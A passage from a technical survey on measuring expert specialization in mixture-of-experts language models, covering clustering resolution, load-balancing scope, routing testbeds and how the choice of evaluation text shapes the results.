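| 5,000 | 0.065 | 0.349 | 0.102 | 0.417 | 0.176 | 0.130 |

### Why finer clusters give higher scores

Part of this rise is guaranteed. Merging two clusters adds their shares together, and for any positive numbers

$$(a_1+a_2)\log\frac{a_1+a_2}{b_1+b_2} \;\le\; a_1\log\frac{a_1}{b_1} + a_2\log\frac{a_2}{b_2}$$

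Applying this to both halves of the Jensen-Shannon divergence shows that merging clusters can never raise the divergence. For example, suppose four clusters each have a base rate of 25% and an expert's shares are 50%, 0%, 25% and 25%. The expert's score is 0.16. After merging the first two clusters and the last two, the expert's shares and the base rates are all 50%, and the score is 0.

The guarantee is exact when every fine cluster lies inside one coarse cluster. Separate runs of k-means don't produce nested clusters, so a score can occasionally fall. The routing score of the names expert drops from 0.186 with 1,000 clusters to 0.176 with 5,000, although subtracting a larger baseline may also contribute.

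A rising score does show that an expert has preferences within the coarse clusters, but almost any real expert will have some. The two sides of the inequality are equal when the expert has the same preference for both clusters, so an expert that took everything in one coarse cluster, in the usual proportions, would have the same score at every nested resolution.

The rise also doesn't distinguish task experts from subject experts. Herbst and colleagues emphasize that the games expert specializes in a single subject, yet its functional score rises steeply, like the bracket closer's, because the score detects narrowness and both experts are narrow.

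The low scores with 10 clusters are also weak evidence against domain specialists, because those clusters aren't domains. A biology expert's tokens might be scattered over many of them. The published example from the 10-cluster grouping is a set of word stems such as "analys" and "synth". The examples for 50 and 100 clusters are three-digit numbers and capitalized word fragments. Recognizable subjects such as economics and computing appear only among the examples for 1,000 clusters.

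The routing version can miss domain specialization altogether. If the clusters in the worked example are punctuation and words, the experts in pattern A score only 0.02 or 0.03, even though each serves a single domain, while the punctuation expert in pattern D scores 0.55.

Even a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an expert is narrow. Herbst and colleagues describe a divergence of 0.4 as a strong bias towards a narrow set of tokens. An expert could reach that score by giving 60% of its promotions to a niche that the layer's other experts rarely promote. But it would get the same score by promoting only clusters that make up 40% of the base rate, in their usual proportions, even though those clusters cover a wide range of tokens.

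Herbst and colleagues have other evidence, including a test of whether experts promote the words that their descriptions predict. For most experts, the description had an F1 score above 0.8, but half the test examples were positive, so answering "yes" every time would score 0.67. When Lasy and colleagues retested the method on OLMoE with 15% positive examples and a stricter scorer, it averaged 0.31, slightly below the raw token lookup, and 19% of the descriptions scored zero. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, but the retest suggests that many descriptions cover only part of what their expert receives.

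A better test of fine-grained specialization would add a second baseline at each resolution, because the random-expert baseline removes sampling noise but not the rise in scores that comes from using finer clusters. To measure that rise, an analyst could assign token types to clusters at random while keeping each expert's token counts and the cluster sizes the same. The difference between the scores for the real and random clusters would show how much the meaningful grouping adds at that resolution. If the difference were largest with 10 or 50 clusters, the experts would mainly specialize in broad groups of tokens, even though their raw scores kept rising with finer clusters. The claim of fine-grained specialization would have much better support if the difference were largest with thousands of clusters. The difference must fall to zero by the point where every token type has its own cluster,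 because the real and random groupings are then identical.

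## How load balancing changes specialization and its measurement

Load balancing affects specialization scores in two ways. During training, it influences which tokens each expert receives, and therefore what each expert learns. It can also change a score without changing the experts or the router's preferences, because it alters the routing counts that the metrics use. Most comparisons between models mix the two effects.

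### Two ways to balance load

The usual method is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that training minimizes alongside the error in predicting the next token. An early version in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) penalized variation in load between experts. The common form today is

$$L_{\text{bal}} = E\sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the assignments in a batch, and $P_i$ is the average softmax weight that the router gives expert $i$ over all the tokens in that batch, including those that go elsewhere. If the shares and weights are all equal, the loss is 1. If a top-1 router gives one expert every token with full weight, it is $E$.

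The share $f_i$ comes from counting, so it doesn't change smoothly with the router's parameters, and training can lower the loss only through $P_i$. The slope of the loss with respect to $P_i$ is $E f_i$, so training pushes $P_i$ down most strongly for the busiest experts.

A low balancing loss doesn't guarantee an even load. If every $P_i$ equals $1/E$, the loss is $\sum_i f_i = 1$ however uneven the token shares $f_i$ are. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025), from Microsoft, describes this failure in a model that sends each token to one of 96 experts. In the first layer, the loss approached its minimum while one expert received almost no tokens and another nearly three times an equal share.

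Bias-based balancing, which *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced, gives each expert an adjustable number $b_i$. The layer chooses the $k$ experts with the highest score plus bias. After each training step, the biases change by a small fixed amount $\eta$:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar n - n_i)$$

where $n_i$ is the expert's load in that step and $\bar n$ is the average load. Overloaded experts become a little harder to select and underloaded ones a little easier. The bias affects only the selection, and the weights in the layer's output still come from the original scores.

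An analyst who infers the chosen experts from the router's scores alone will therefore miscount the routing in such a model, and the error can be large. In some training runs in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026), the scores in one layer fell towards zero, and the biases decided most of the choices for a thousand steps.

### The same router with a different score

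Biases also make it easy to isolate load balancing's effect on measurement. Suppose a layer with two experts and top-1 routing receives equal amounts of code and prose. The router scores expert 1 above expert 2 by 3 points on every code token and by 1 point on every prose token. Without biases, expert 1 receives every token, and the mutual information between expert and domain is zero. A bias of −2 on expert 1 sends all the prose to expert 2 and raises the mutual information to its maximum of 1 bit, even though the router distinguishes the domains equally well in both cases.

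Balancing can also lower the mutual information between text type and expert. Suppose code makes up three quarters of the text, and the router sends all code to expert 1 and all prose to expert 2. The mutual information is 0.81 bits. A bias that equalizes the load must move a third of the code to expert 2, which reduces the mutual information to 0.31 bits.

Equal load also limits how much of an expert's input can come from a rare domain. An expert with an average load processes $k/E$ of all tokens, and domain $d$ can supply at most $p(d)$ of all tokens, so

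$$p(d\mid e) \le \frac{p(d)\,E}{k}$$

For OLMoE's arXiv expert, this limit is the 4% estimated earlier. With weaker balancing, the same expert could have a lighter load and look much purer. Weaker balancing can also increase the distance from uniform use even if experts don't separate by domain, because that measure includes load imbalance.

### Balanced overall, separated or not

The load across all text can be even with any amount of domain separation. In the worked example, every expert receives 500 of the 2,000 tokens both under pattern A, where the domains are completely separate, and under pattern C, where routing does not depend on domain.

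The outcome changes if each domain must be balanced separately. The table gives the balancing loss for each pattern, assuming the router puts all its weight on the expert it chooses, so that $P_i=f_i$.

| Pattern | Loss over all the text | Average loss within each domain | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1.12 | 0.09 |

When the loss is computed over all the text, it is the same for A, C and D. When it is computed within each domain, it is lowest for C and as high for A as for B, which leaves half the experts idle.

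The set of tokens over which training encourages equal load is the balancing scope. Its effect follows from the formula. Divide a global batch, meaning all the text in one training step, into $J$ smaller batches of equal size, and let $f_i^j$ and $P_i^j$ be the values in batch $j$. The average of the separate losses is

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j E\sum_i f_i^jP_i^j = E\sum_i \bar f_i\bar P_i + E\sum_i \operatorname{Cov}_j\big(f_i^j,P_i^j\big)$$

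where the bars are averages over the batches. The first term on the right is the loss for the global batch. The covariance is positive when the router favours an expert more in some batches than in others. If each small batch contains one domain, this is exactly the kind of difference that a domain affinity score measures, so balancing each batch separately trains the model to have a low score.

Local balancing also penalizes pattern D, in which the router sorts tokens only by type. It therefore suppresses apparent domain specialization as well as real domain specialization. An even load within each domain does not prove that the router ignores domain, because the router could send commas to one expert and words to another in code, then do the reverse in prose.

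*Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) provides some direct evidence that balance and specialization are compatible. It combined the usual balancing loss with two losses that encourage specialization, and load balance stayed essentially unchanged. Removing the balancing loss made load balance much worse.

### Balancing over more text

*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that most open training software calculates the balancing loss on each device's share of the batch, called a micro-batch, and then averages the results. For a large model, a micro-batch may hold only a few sequences, and developers often build each micro-batch from a single domain. The loss then penalizes the router for sending a micro-batch of code mainly to a few experts.

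The remedy is to add up the expert counts from all devices before calculating the load-balancing loss. If the devices can't process the whole global batch at once, a buffer accumulates the counts until the step is complete. Qiu and colleagues tested this on models of 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters. The table shows the smallest model's perplexity after training on 120 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

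| Balancing method | Scope | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | 4 sequences | 8.167 |
| Auxiliary loss at half strength | 4 sequences | 8.154 |
| Auxiliary loss at one-eighth strength | 4 sequences | 8.159 |
| Auxiliary loss | As many tokens as in 4 sequences, drawn at random from the global batch | 8.041 |
| Auxiliary loss | 512 sequences | 8.038 |
| Bias | 4 sequences | 8.521 |
| Bias | 512 sequences | 8.080 |

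A wider scope includes more tokens, which makes the estimated loads less noisy, and more varied text. The random sample controls for the number of tokens, because it contains no more than the narrow scope but has the variety of the global batch. It gives almost the entire improvement, while weakening the local loss recovers very little of it. Perplexity also fell in the larger models, from 5.778 to 5.603 in the 15-billion-parameter model when its scope grew from 16 to 512 sequences, and from 5.862 to 5.779 in the largest model.

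Widening the balancing scope helps more when it happens earlier in training. In longer runs of the small model, perplexity was 7.383 with a scope of two sequences throughout and 7.199 with 512 throughout. Switching from two to 512 after a tenth of training gave 7.283, and switching halfway gave 7.322. Switching therefore achieved only part of the improvement, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to routers settling early in training.

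These results show that balancing scope changes what a model learns, but perplexity can't show that the improvement comes from domain specialization. To test for specialization, Qiu and colleagues compared how often the models selected each expert on held-out text from different domains. With local balancing, the models used experts almost evenly on English literature, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. With global balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, which hardly overlapped with the most-used experts for code.

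The difference is in the direction the formula predicts. It doesn't show whether experts specialize by domain or by vocabulary, because Chinese and code have very different tokens and global balancing also permits more sorting by token type. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis relies mainly on selection frequencies and lacks more rigorous validation. They also suggest that local balancing partly explains the weak domain structure in models such as Mixtral. An alternative explanation is that Mixtral's experts began as copies of a dense network.

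Global balancing slowed training of the largest model by 5.8%, mostly because the load within individual micro-batches became less even. This slowdown helps explain why developers still use narrower scopes. Adding a local loss at 1% of the global loss's strength cut the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only slightly, from 5.779 to 5.795.

### DeepSeek's comparison

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* had already linked the scope of load balancing to specialization in December 2024. It compares two models of about 16 billion parameters, one balanced by an auxiliary loss within each sequence and the other by biases updated from the whole batch. DeepSeek ran both on three domains of the Pile's test set and plotted each expert's load relative to an equal share. The bias-balanced model showed stronger domain patterns in all layers.

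Relative load is lift over uniform use, so it could include overall imbalance. That imbalance probably accounts for little of the difference, since bias-based balancing usually keeps overall load very even. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* reports that the busiest expert in an average layer exceeded an equal share by only 4% on the whole validation set. However, the Pile's mix of text may differ from that of the training data, and a router balanced on one mix may not be balanced on another.

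The larger problem is that the two models differ in both the method and the scope of load balancing. DeepSeek separated these factors in a further experiment on smaller models, but reported only the validation loss.

| Balancing method and scope | 1-billion-parameter models | 3-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss, each sequence | 2.258 | 2.085 |
| Auxiliary loss, whole batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |
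| Bias, whole batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |

The two methods performed equally well when they used the same scope. This makes scope the more likely cause of the different expert loads too, though the experiment didn't measure those loads.

The term "auxiliary-loss-free" can also mislead. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that DeepSeek-V3 itself kept a very weak loss on each sequence to prevent extreme imbalance, a detail that classifying models simply as "with loss" or "without loss" would hide.

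### The MoE Routing Testbed

Natural training data rarely comes with a correct division of labour to compare a router against. Falke and colleagues, at Amazon, built a dataset that makes one easier to define, with equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Their small model has one mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to 4 of 32 experts. Each language can therefore have its own four experts while every expert carries the same load.

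Digits, punctuation and names can occur in any language, so the researchers trained a classifier to find the tokens that indicate a particular language. They removed attention from the classifier because, with it, the classifier would have inferred a comma's language from the surrounding words. The classifier correctly identified the language of 79% of test tokens. The researchers counted a token as domain-specific if the classifier identified its language correctly and confidently, and as generic otherwise.

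The reference router reserves four experts for each language's domain-specific tokens. At its best split, about half and half, it had a lower validation loss than any learned router. Falke and colleagues therefore use this arrangement as an upper bound on performance, though one they didn't test might do better.

They score learned routers with two metrics. Routing purity takes the largest share of each expert's tokens that come from one domain and averages it over the experts:

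$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_i \max_d p(d\mid i)$$

Only domain-specific tokens count towards purity. Expert utilization adds up the experts' loads but ignores anything above an equal share:

$$\text{utilization} = \sum_i \min\left(f_i,\frac{1}{E}\right)$$

If every token in the worked example counts as domain-specific, the scores are as follows.

| Pattern | Routing purity | Expert utilization |
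|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 (experts in use only) | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 0.65 | 1 |

Pattern C has no specialization but a purity of 0.5, because with two domains, one must supply at least half of an expert's tokens. With $D$ domains, purity can't fall below $1/D$. Falke and colleagues give $1/E$ as the minimum for both purity and utilization, which would be 0.031 in their main experiment. But that experiment has eight domains, so the true minimum for purity is 1/8, or 0.125. Utilization also can't fall below 0.125, because top-4 routing always uses at least four of the 32 experts. The error doesn't affect the ranking of the routers, but a reader relying on the published range might think a purity of 0.125 indicates slight specialization when it indicates none.

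### What the 98 configurations showed

Falke and colleagues trained the small model in 98 configurations, with scopes of 1, 2, 8, 16 or 64 sequences. They tried bias-based balancing, the auxiliary loss at many strengths, and two methods that calculate an even assignment directly. One gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens, and the other gives them approximately the same number.

With a scope of one sequence, weakening the auxiliary loss raised purity and lowered utilization along an almost straight line. Wider scopes gave higher purity at the same utilization, and at sufficiently wide scopes, all four methods performed similarly. Falke and colleagues conclude that scope matters more than method, which agrees with the perplexity results from Qiu and colleagues. However, Falke and colleagues tested biases only at the widest scope, so their experiments don't show how biases behave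 at narrow ones.

Some systems limit how many tokens an expert may process on each device and drop the excess. In the testbed, these limits reduced the highest purity any configuration reached. When the limits were strict, strong local balancing gave the lowest validation loss, because dropping tokens raised the loss more than specialization lowered it. Balancing over a wide scope therefore helps only if the system can process the resulting uneven local loads.

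In a model with four mixture-of-experts layers, purity varied greatly with depth. It was low in the first of these layers in every configuration, and higher in the last than in any single-layer model. If an early layer of one model is compared with a late layer of another, an effect of depth could easily be mistaken for an effect of balancing.

To test this at larger scale, Falke and colleagues trained models 35 times the size, with 9.6 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary training data. Scopes of 4, 16 and 64 sequences all gave a utilization of about 0.96, but validation loss fell as the scope widened. The largest improvements were on specialized text such as arXiv papers and mathematics. These results confirm that wider scopes improve performance at scale, but they are only indirect evidence of greater specialization, because the ordinary data had no reference domains from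 which to calculate purity.

Languages with separate scripts are also the easiest domains to tell apart. The classifier had no access to context, so purity counts only tokens whose identity alone reveals their language. A router that looked up each token in a fixed table could reach a purity of 1. The testbed can't show how well a router would separate domains that share most of their vocabulary, such as legal and medical texts in English.

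### Why a balancing loss hides shared directions

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a theory of how balancing changes the router itself. Their Proposition 2 begins by splitting each token's hidden state into a part $\mu$ that all the tokens share and a part $\xi_i$ that differs between tokens and averages to zero:

$$x_i = \mu + \xi_i$$

They replace the usual balancing loss with a simpler one, the squared distance between the router's average softmax weights and equal weights. When the scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, and expert $e$'s weight is about

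$$g_e \approx \frac{1}{E} + \frac{z_e-\bar z}{E}$$

where $z_e$ is the expert's score and $\bar z$ is the average score over all the experts. Averaging over tokens removes the contributions of the $\xi_i$. If $m=W_r\mu$ is the set of scores that the shared part produces, then

$$L \approx \frac{1}{E^2}\sum_e (m_e-\bar m)^2$$

The loss is close to zero only when $\mu$ adds nearly the same amount to every expert's score. Adding a constant to all the scores changes neither the softmax nor the top $k$, so training has in effect removed $\mu$'s influence on routing.

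By the same calculation, balancing over a narrower scope can make the router ignore more of its input. Suppose the shared part is $\mu+\delta$ in code and $\mu-\delta$ in prose. If load is balanced over equal amounts of both, $\delta$ cancels out and the router only has to ignore $\mu$. If each domain is balanced separately, the router must ignore both $\mu+\delta$ and $\mu-\delta$, and therefore also $\delta$, the direction that distinguishes code from prose. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest Proposition 2 as a possible explanation for the loss of specialization that Qiu and colleagues saw with local balancing.

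The result depends on the small scores, the simplified loss and a router trained only to balance load. In a real model, the router also learns to predict text, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect it to weaken shared directions but not remove them completely.

In the open model gpt-oss-20b, reportedly trained with an auxiliary loss for load balancing, the hidden states of tokens in the same passage become more alike in the deeper layers, but the router's scores do not. The router responds only weakly to the main direction that the hidden states share. Trinity-Mini, an open model that uses bias-based balancing, shows no sign of this suppression.

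The contrast fits the theory, but other differences between the models could also explain it. The optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter updates, was AdamW for gpt-oss-20b and Muon for Trinity-Mini. Trinity-Mini's hidden states also don't become more alike with depth, so its router has less of a shared direction to suppress. And Trinity-Mini may not have been trained entirely without a balancing loss, because the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which also covers Trinity-Mini, describes an additional loss on each sequence.

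*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (October 2026) provides a more controlled test. It compares training with AdamW, training with Muon, and training with AdamW for the router and Muon for the rest of the model. In all three, adding a balancing loss made the shared direction's contribution more equal across experts, as Proposition 2 predicts. But with the same balancing, the cosine similarity between the layer's inputs was about 0.33 higher when the rest of the model was trained with Muon instead of AdamW. The difference between gpt-oss-20b and Trinity-Mini could therefore come from the optimizer as well as from balancing.

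### Comparing models trained in different ways

To measure how balancing affects learning, researchers need models that differ only in balancing. The models must have the same architecture (including the number of experts, $k$ and any shared experts), optimizer, amount of training and limits on expert capacity. They also need the same training text, arranged in the same way, because a balancing scope of one sequence is less restrictive when the sequence mixes several domains. When researchers compare scopes, the overall load balance should match too. Using the same loss coefficient doesn't guarantee this, so they have to check the loads, as Falke and colleagues did for their large models.

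During evaluation, both models should process identical text, and the counts must come from the experts that actually ran, including the effect of any routing biases. Layers should be compared at similar depths. Each domain score should be reported with the overall expert loads and a score that holds token type fixed, since a wider balancing scope allows more sorting by both vocabulary and domain.

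Released models almost never meet the first set of conditions, but an analyst can still estimate the measurement effect. The analyst records each model's router scores on the same text, adds biases that give every expert an equal load, and recounts the choices without rerunning the model. If a gap between two models disappears after this adjustment, it came from how their loads were balanced on that text. Any gap that remains must come from the scores themselves, though the adjustment can't show whether balancing, the optimizer or the training data made those scores different.

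## How the evaluation text changes the answer

OLMoE sends nearly every arXiv token to one first-layer expert, but it uses its experts far more evenly on general web pages. On exam questions, the experts it uses most are almost the same for every subject. The model is the same in all three cases, so changing the text alone can change whether its experts look specialized.

### Distinct domains and mixed labels

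Domains with very different texts get higher specialization scores because their hidden states are further apart. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared pairs of passages, drawn from 100 passages of general web text and 100 of mathematical web text, in the middle layers of five models. Passages with similar hidden states used similar experts, and hidden states were less similar between a general passage and a mathematical one than between two passages from the same collection. Comparing Arabic with code will therefore usually show more specialization than comparing microeconomics with macroeconomics, although some of the increase comes from the difference in vocabulary.

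Mixed labels lower the scores because a label's routing distribution is an average over all the text with that label. In pattern A of the worked example, code and prose have a Domain Isolation of 1. Suppose the analyst replaces prose with a "computing" label that is half code and half prose. Its tokens spread evenly over all four experts, and its cosine similarity to code is 0.71. Isolation falls to 0.29, even though every token still goes to the same expert. Merging labels can also lower mutual information, just as merging token clusters can lower a divergence.

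Humanity's Last Exam, which Wang, Lu and colleagues label "Knowledge", has the lowest isolation of any DBES partition in all five models, probably partly because of averaging over subjects. The exam's difficulty and format could also contribute. Scoring the subjects separately would help test this, since their isolation should rise if averaging is a cause.

### Templates and short inputs

Benchmark questions usually come with a fixed template, such as an instruction and a list of lettered options. Suppose a fraction $a$ of the tokens belongs to the template, and those tokens route the same way in every domain. If $t$ is the template's routing distribution and $c_d$ that of the domain's own text, the analyst observes

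$$p_d = a\,t + (1-a)\,c_d \qquad\text{and so}\qquad p_1-p_2 = (1-a)(c_1-c_2)$$

The template multiplies every difference between two domains by $1-a$, where $a$ is the template's share of the tokens, and mutual information can fall by a larger proportion. In pattern A, adding a 40-token template whose tokens spread evenly over the four experts lowers mutual information from 1 bit to 0.28 bits for 60-token questions, but only to 0.86 bits for 960-token passages.

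Short inputs hide specialization when they share a template. Without a template, they can exaggerate it, because having few tokens in total biases estimates of mutual information upwards.

Longer inputs help only if the added text is new. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick repeated passages up to 12 times and found that expert use became more similar across unrelated passages, approaching the similarity between passages from the same domain. Repetition strengthens the direction that the hidden states share.

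Removing the chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking, made gpt-oss-20b use less similar experts for unrelated texts. Excluding the template's tokens from the counts does not fully remove its effect, because attention carries information from the template into later tokens.

### Two opposed headlines

Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether domain experts exist. In January, Wang, Xu and colleagues reported the "standing committee" of experts that serves every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, April) reports that domain-specific experts exist in all ten models examined.

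| | Wang, Xu and colleagues | Do and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A group of experts within one layer | A single expert, chosen from the whole model |
| Models | OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Ten, from 3.8 to 120 billion parameters |
| Main text | MMLU, with its subjects merged into nine domains | Mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU |
| Measure | Average router weight, by default at the last token | Use on mathematics and preference for important tokens, then accuracy with the expert's weight tripled |
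| Compares domains when selecting experts | Yes | No |
| Main result | Committees of one to five experts hold up to 70.5% of a layer's routing weight | Accuracy rises in every model, by 3% to 45% |

To find a committee, Wang, Xu and colleagues rank a layer's experts by average router weight in each domain. An expert is a candidate if it ranks in the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains (at least eight of the nine). The committee consists of the candidates with the best trade-off between a high average rank and a stable rank across domains.

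The clearest evidence that domains share experts is the overlap between their sets of top eight experts. The Jaccard similarity of two sets, which is the number of experts in both divided by the number in either, averages 0.87 in OLMoE. Two domains therefore typically share about 7.5 of their top eight experts, whereas random sets would share one on average.

Most of the weight that the committees hold follows from their members being chosen almost every time. If a router always chose the same $k$ experts and weighted them equally, each would hold $1/k$ of the weight. The four committee members in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses six routed experts per token, would then hold 66.7%, and they actually hold 70.5%. The three in layer 16 of OLMoE would hold 37.5% and actually hold 44.0%, and the five in layer 33 of Qwen3-30B-A3B would hold 62.5% and actually hold 67.0%.

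Do and colleagues start from tokens instead. They use gradients to estimate how much each token of a question matters to the model's loss, and label the top 15% to 50% as domain-specific. The score of expert $e$ on domain $D$ is

$$g(e) = P(e\mid D)\,\big[P(S\mid e)-P(C\mid e)\big]$$

where $P(e\mid D)$ is how often the router uses the expert on that domain, and the bracket is the share of the expert's tokens that are important ($S$) minus the share that are not ($C$).

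Every quantity in this formula comes from text in one domain, so an expert that handles the important words of any question, in law as well as mathematics, can get the top score for mathematics. The score also doesn't account for how common important tokens are. Suppose 15% of all tokens are important. One expert handles half of all tokens, and 30% of the tokens it handles are important, so it scores $0.5\times(0.3-0.7)=-0.2$. Another handles 1% of all tokens, with no preference for important ones, and ranks higher with a score of $0.01\times(0.15-0.85)=-0.007$. Subtracting the 15% base rate instead of the share of unimportant tokens would put the two experts in the right order.

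The accuracy gains don't make up for the missing comparison, because Do and colleagues report no test that boosts a randomly chosen expert, or that boosts the mathematics expert on an unrelated subject such as law. In one of their own checks, on biology questions with gpt-oss-20b, accuracy was 77.0% whether the selected experts' weights were multiplied by 10 or by 0.1. The unmodified model scored 76.4%, and the best setting, a factor of 5, scored 78.7%. Reducing the weights should have lowered accuracy if these experts held the model's knowledge of biology.

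The results are compatible, although the titles suggest otherwise. Experts that rank highly in every subject can coexist with others that matter mainly for one. Wang, Xu and colleagues assign domain knowledge to the experts outside the committee, and their procedure first keeps only the domains whose routing weights form a distinct cluster. Both papers study OLMoE, but neither checks whether the mathematics expert in one is a committee member in the other, which would mean that one paper classes it as a specialist and the other as a generalist.

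### Could MMLU's format create the committee?

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick point out that MMLU's questions have fewer than 100 tokens, and suggest that committees may reflect sentence structure that the questions share. Reading the router at the last token could make the effect much stronger, because multiple-choice prompts often end with the same cue, such as "Answer:". The router will tend to choose similar experts for an identical token after a similar template, whether the question is about law or chemistry.

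The tokens that Wang, Xu and colleagues associate with committee members fit this explanation. They include "Which", "What", "Suppose", the question mark, "the" and "in", all of which are common in exam questions on any subject.

The paper answers the objection with a second analysis on C4, a web crawl, using 100 samples in each of ten languages. The languages were grouped into four domains, and the samples averaged roughly 350 to 470 tokens. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had small committees, which a shared exam format can't have produced this time. In the layers the paper reports, one to four experts held 12% to 66% of the routing weight.

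Most committee members, though, change with the corpus. In the 14 layers that appear in both analyses, the published MMLU and C4 lists share one expert in eight layers and none in the other six, so only eight of the 32 committee members on MMLU reappear on C4. Chance would produce one, so some experts do lead on both kinds of text. The comparison somewhat understates the continuity, because an expert can rank highly in every domain and still miss the final selection. C4 also differs from MMLU in language as well as format.

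Format therefore can't explain why committees exist, but it may well explain which experts are in them on MMLU. Researchers could test this by putting the same questions in several templates, recording the routing at every token of the question instead of at the last token of the prompt, and checking which experts stay in the committees.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and unanswered questions rose from 3% to at least 36%. With the committee in layer 26 suppressed, about 5% of the answers given were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Suppression evidently damages the model's ability to answer in the required form as well as its knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically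 compare the committee with other experts, so the experiment can't show that the committee is special.

### Who wrote the text

A model can route two texts on the same subject differently because different authors wrote them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this with 30 questions from HMMT, a mathematics competition, and solutions written by 60 language models. They ran the solutions through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the token assignments, and measured the Jaccard similarity between sets.

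The experts used on different models' solutions to the same question overlapped by about 60%. The overlap was about the same for one model's solutions to different questions, and considerably higher for its repeated solutions to the same question. The style of the model that wrote the solution therefore changed expert use about as much as the question did.

The 60% figure is easy to misread. The "different models" are the authors of the solutions, and the comparison is always between two texts inside one mixture-of-experts model. The paper also gives no chance level. If each set contains a fraction $f$ of the layer's experts, two random sets share $f^2$ of the experts and together cover $2f-f^2$, so their expected similarity is roughly

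$$\frac{f^2}{2f-f^2}=\frac{f}{2-f}$$

Two randomly chosen sets that each contain three quarters of the experts would overlap by 60% on average, and two that each contain half would overlap by 33%. The comparison between conditions is therefore more informative than the overlap figure alone. The comparison doesn't rule out domain specialization, because all 30 questions are about mathematics.

Comparisons between domains can be confounded by which model wrote the text. If one model wrote all the legal text and another all the medical text, a difference in their styles would raise the apparent domain specialization.

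### Reading and writing

Routing can also depend on whether the model is reading a prompt or writing a reply. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave Ling-mini, a model tuned to follow instructions, pairs of requests that differed in one respect. Some pairs asked about two concepts in the same style, some asked about one concept once in plain language and once in mathematical language, and some asked for the same competition problem to be solved in two languages. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model read the prompts. While it wrote the replies, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and dropped sharply for others, and the prompts gave no indication of which would happen.

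An analyst who recorded routing only on the prompts would have concluded that the router hardly distinguished the requests. This is probably because paired prompts share much of their wording, while the replies can differ throughout.

In gpt-oss-20b, unrelated prompts can activate nearly the same experts. A question from Humanity's Last Exam and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon did so in the later layers while the model read them, but the experts diverged as the model answered the question. To test how general this was, researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last layers, choosing the ones that a single handwritten paragraph used most. Doing this in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts from four topics by less than 10%. The loss on replies rose substantially, whether gpt-oss-20b or another model had written them, so the discarded experts did matter for replies.

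Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the later layers are already preparing the start of the reply, which in gpt-oss-20b is reasoning that opens much the same way for every prompt. They saw no comparable collapse in a version of ERNIE-4.5 that doesn't reason before answering. The two models differ in many other ways, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Recording expert routing while a model generates its answers doesn't always make its experts look more specialized. In DBES, for example, Qwen3-30B's long reasoning traces had low isolation. Recording during generation also mixes differences between models with differences between their answers. Running every model on the same saved set of answers avoids this, but then each model is measured on text it might not have generated.

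### Random tokens are not neutral

Random tokens are a poor baseline, even though they have no subject, because a model may route them unevenly among its experts. In *SPEED-Bench*, a benchmark for methods that speed up text generation, Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-120b on 32 prompts of about 8,000 random tokens each. In some layers, 20% to 30% of the 128 experts received none of the roughly 256,000 tokens. In the middle layer they examined in detail, the model spread real text of the same length fairly evenly across the experts.

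A distance-from-uniform score computed on meaningless text would therefore indicate that the experts are highly specialized. Someone looking for experts to delete might also conclude that dozens are idle.

The prompts were only partly random, because the script picks a random position in the model's vocabulary list and then takes the tokens that follow it in order. Neighbouring entries can resemble one another, so these prompts may concentrate routing more than independent random draws would.

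When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed web passages, the router's largest softmax weight per token fell on average. A router can therefore give each token's top expert a smaller weight and still send the whole text to fewer experts. The shuffled-label baseline avoids both effects because it uses real documents.

### A design for choosing the text

Measured specialization can take almost any value when an analyst uses only one text per domain. Suppose a layer has two experts, and the analyst has two equally large sources of code and two of prose.

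| Source | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, repository files | 90% | 10% |
| Code, programming tutorials | 60% | 40% |
| Prose, news | 50% | 50% |
| Prose, novels | 20% | 80% |

Comparing repository files with novels gives a mutual information of 0.40 bits between expert and domain. Comparing tutorials with news gives 0.007. With all four sources, the analyst can split the total exactly into variation between domains and variation within them. If $s$ is the source,

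$$I(e;s) = I(e;d) + I(e;s\mid d)$$

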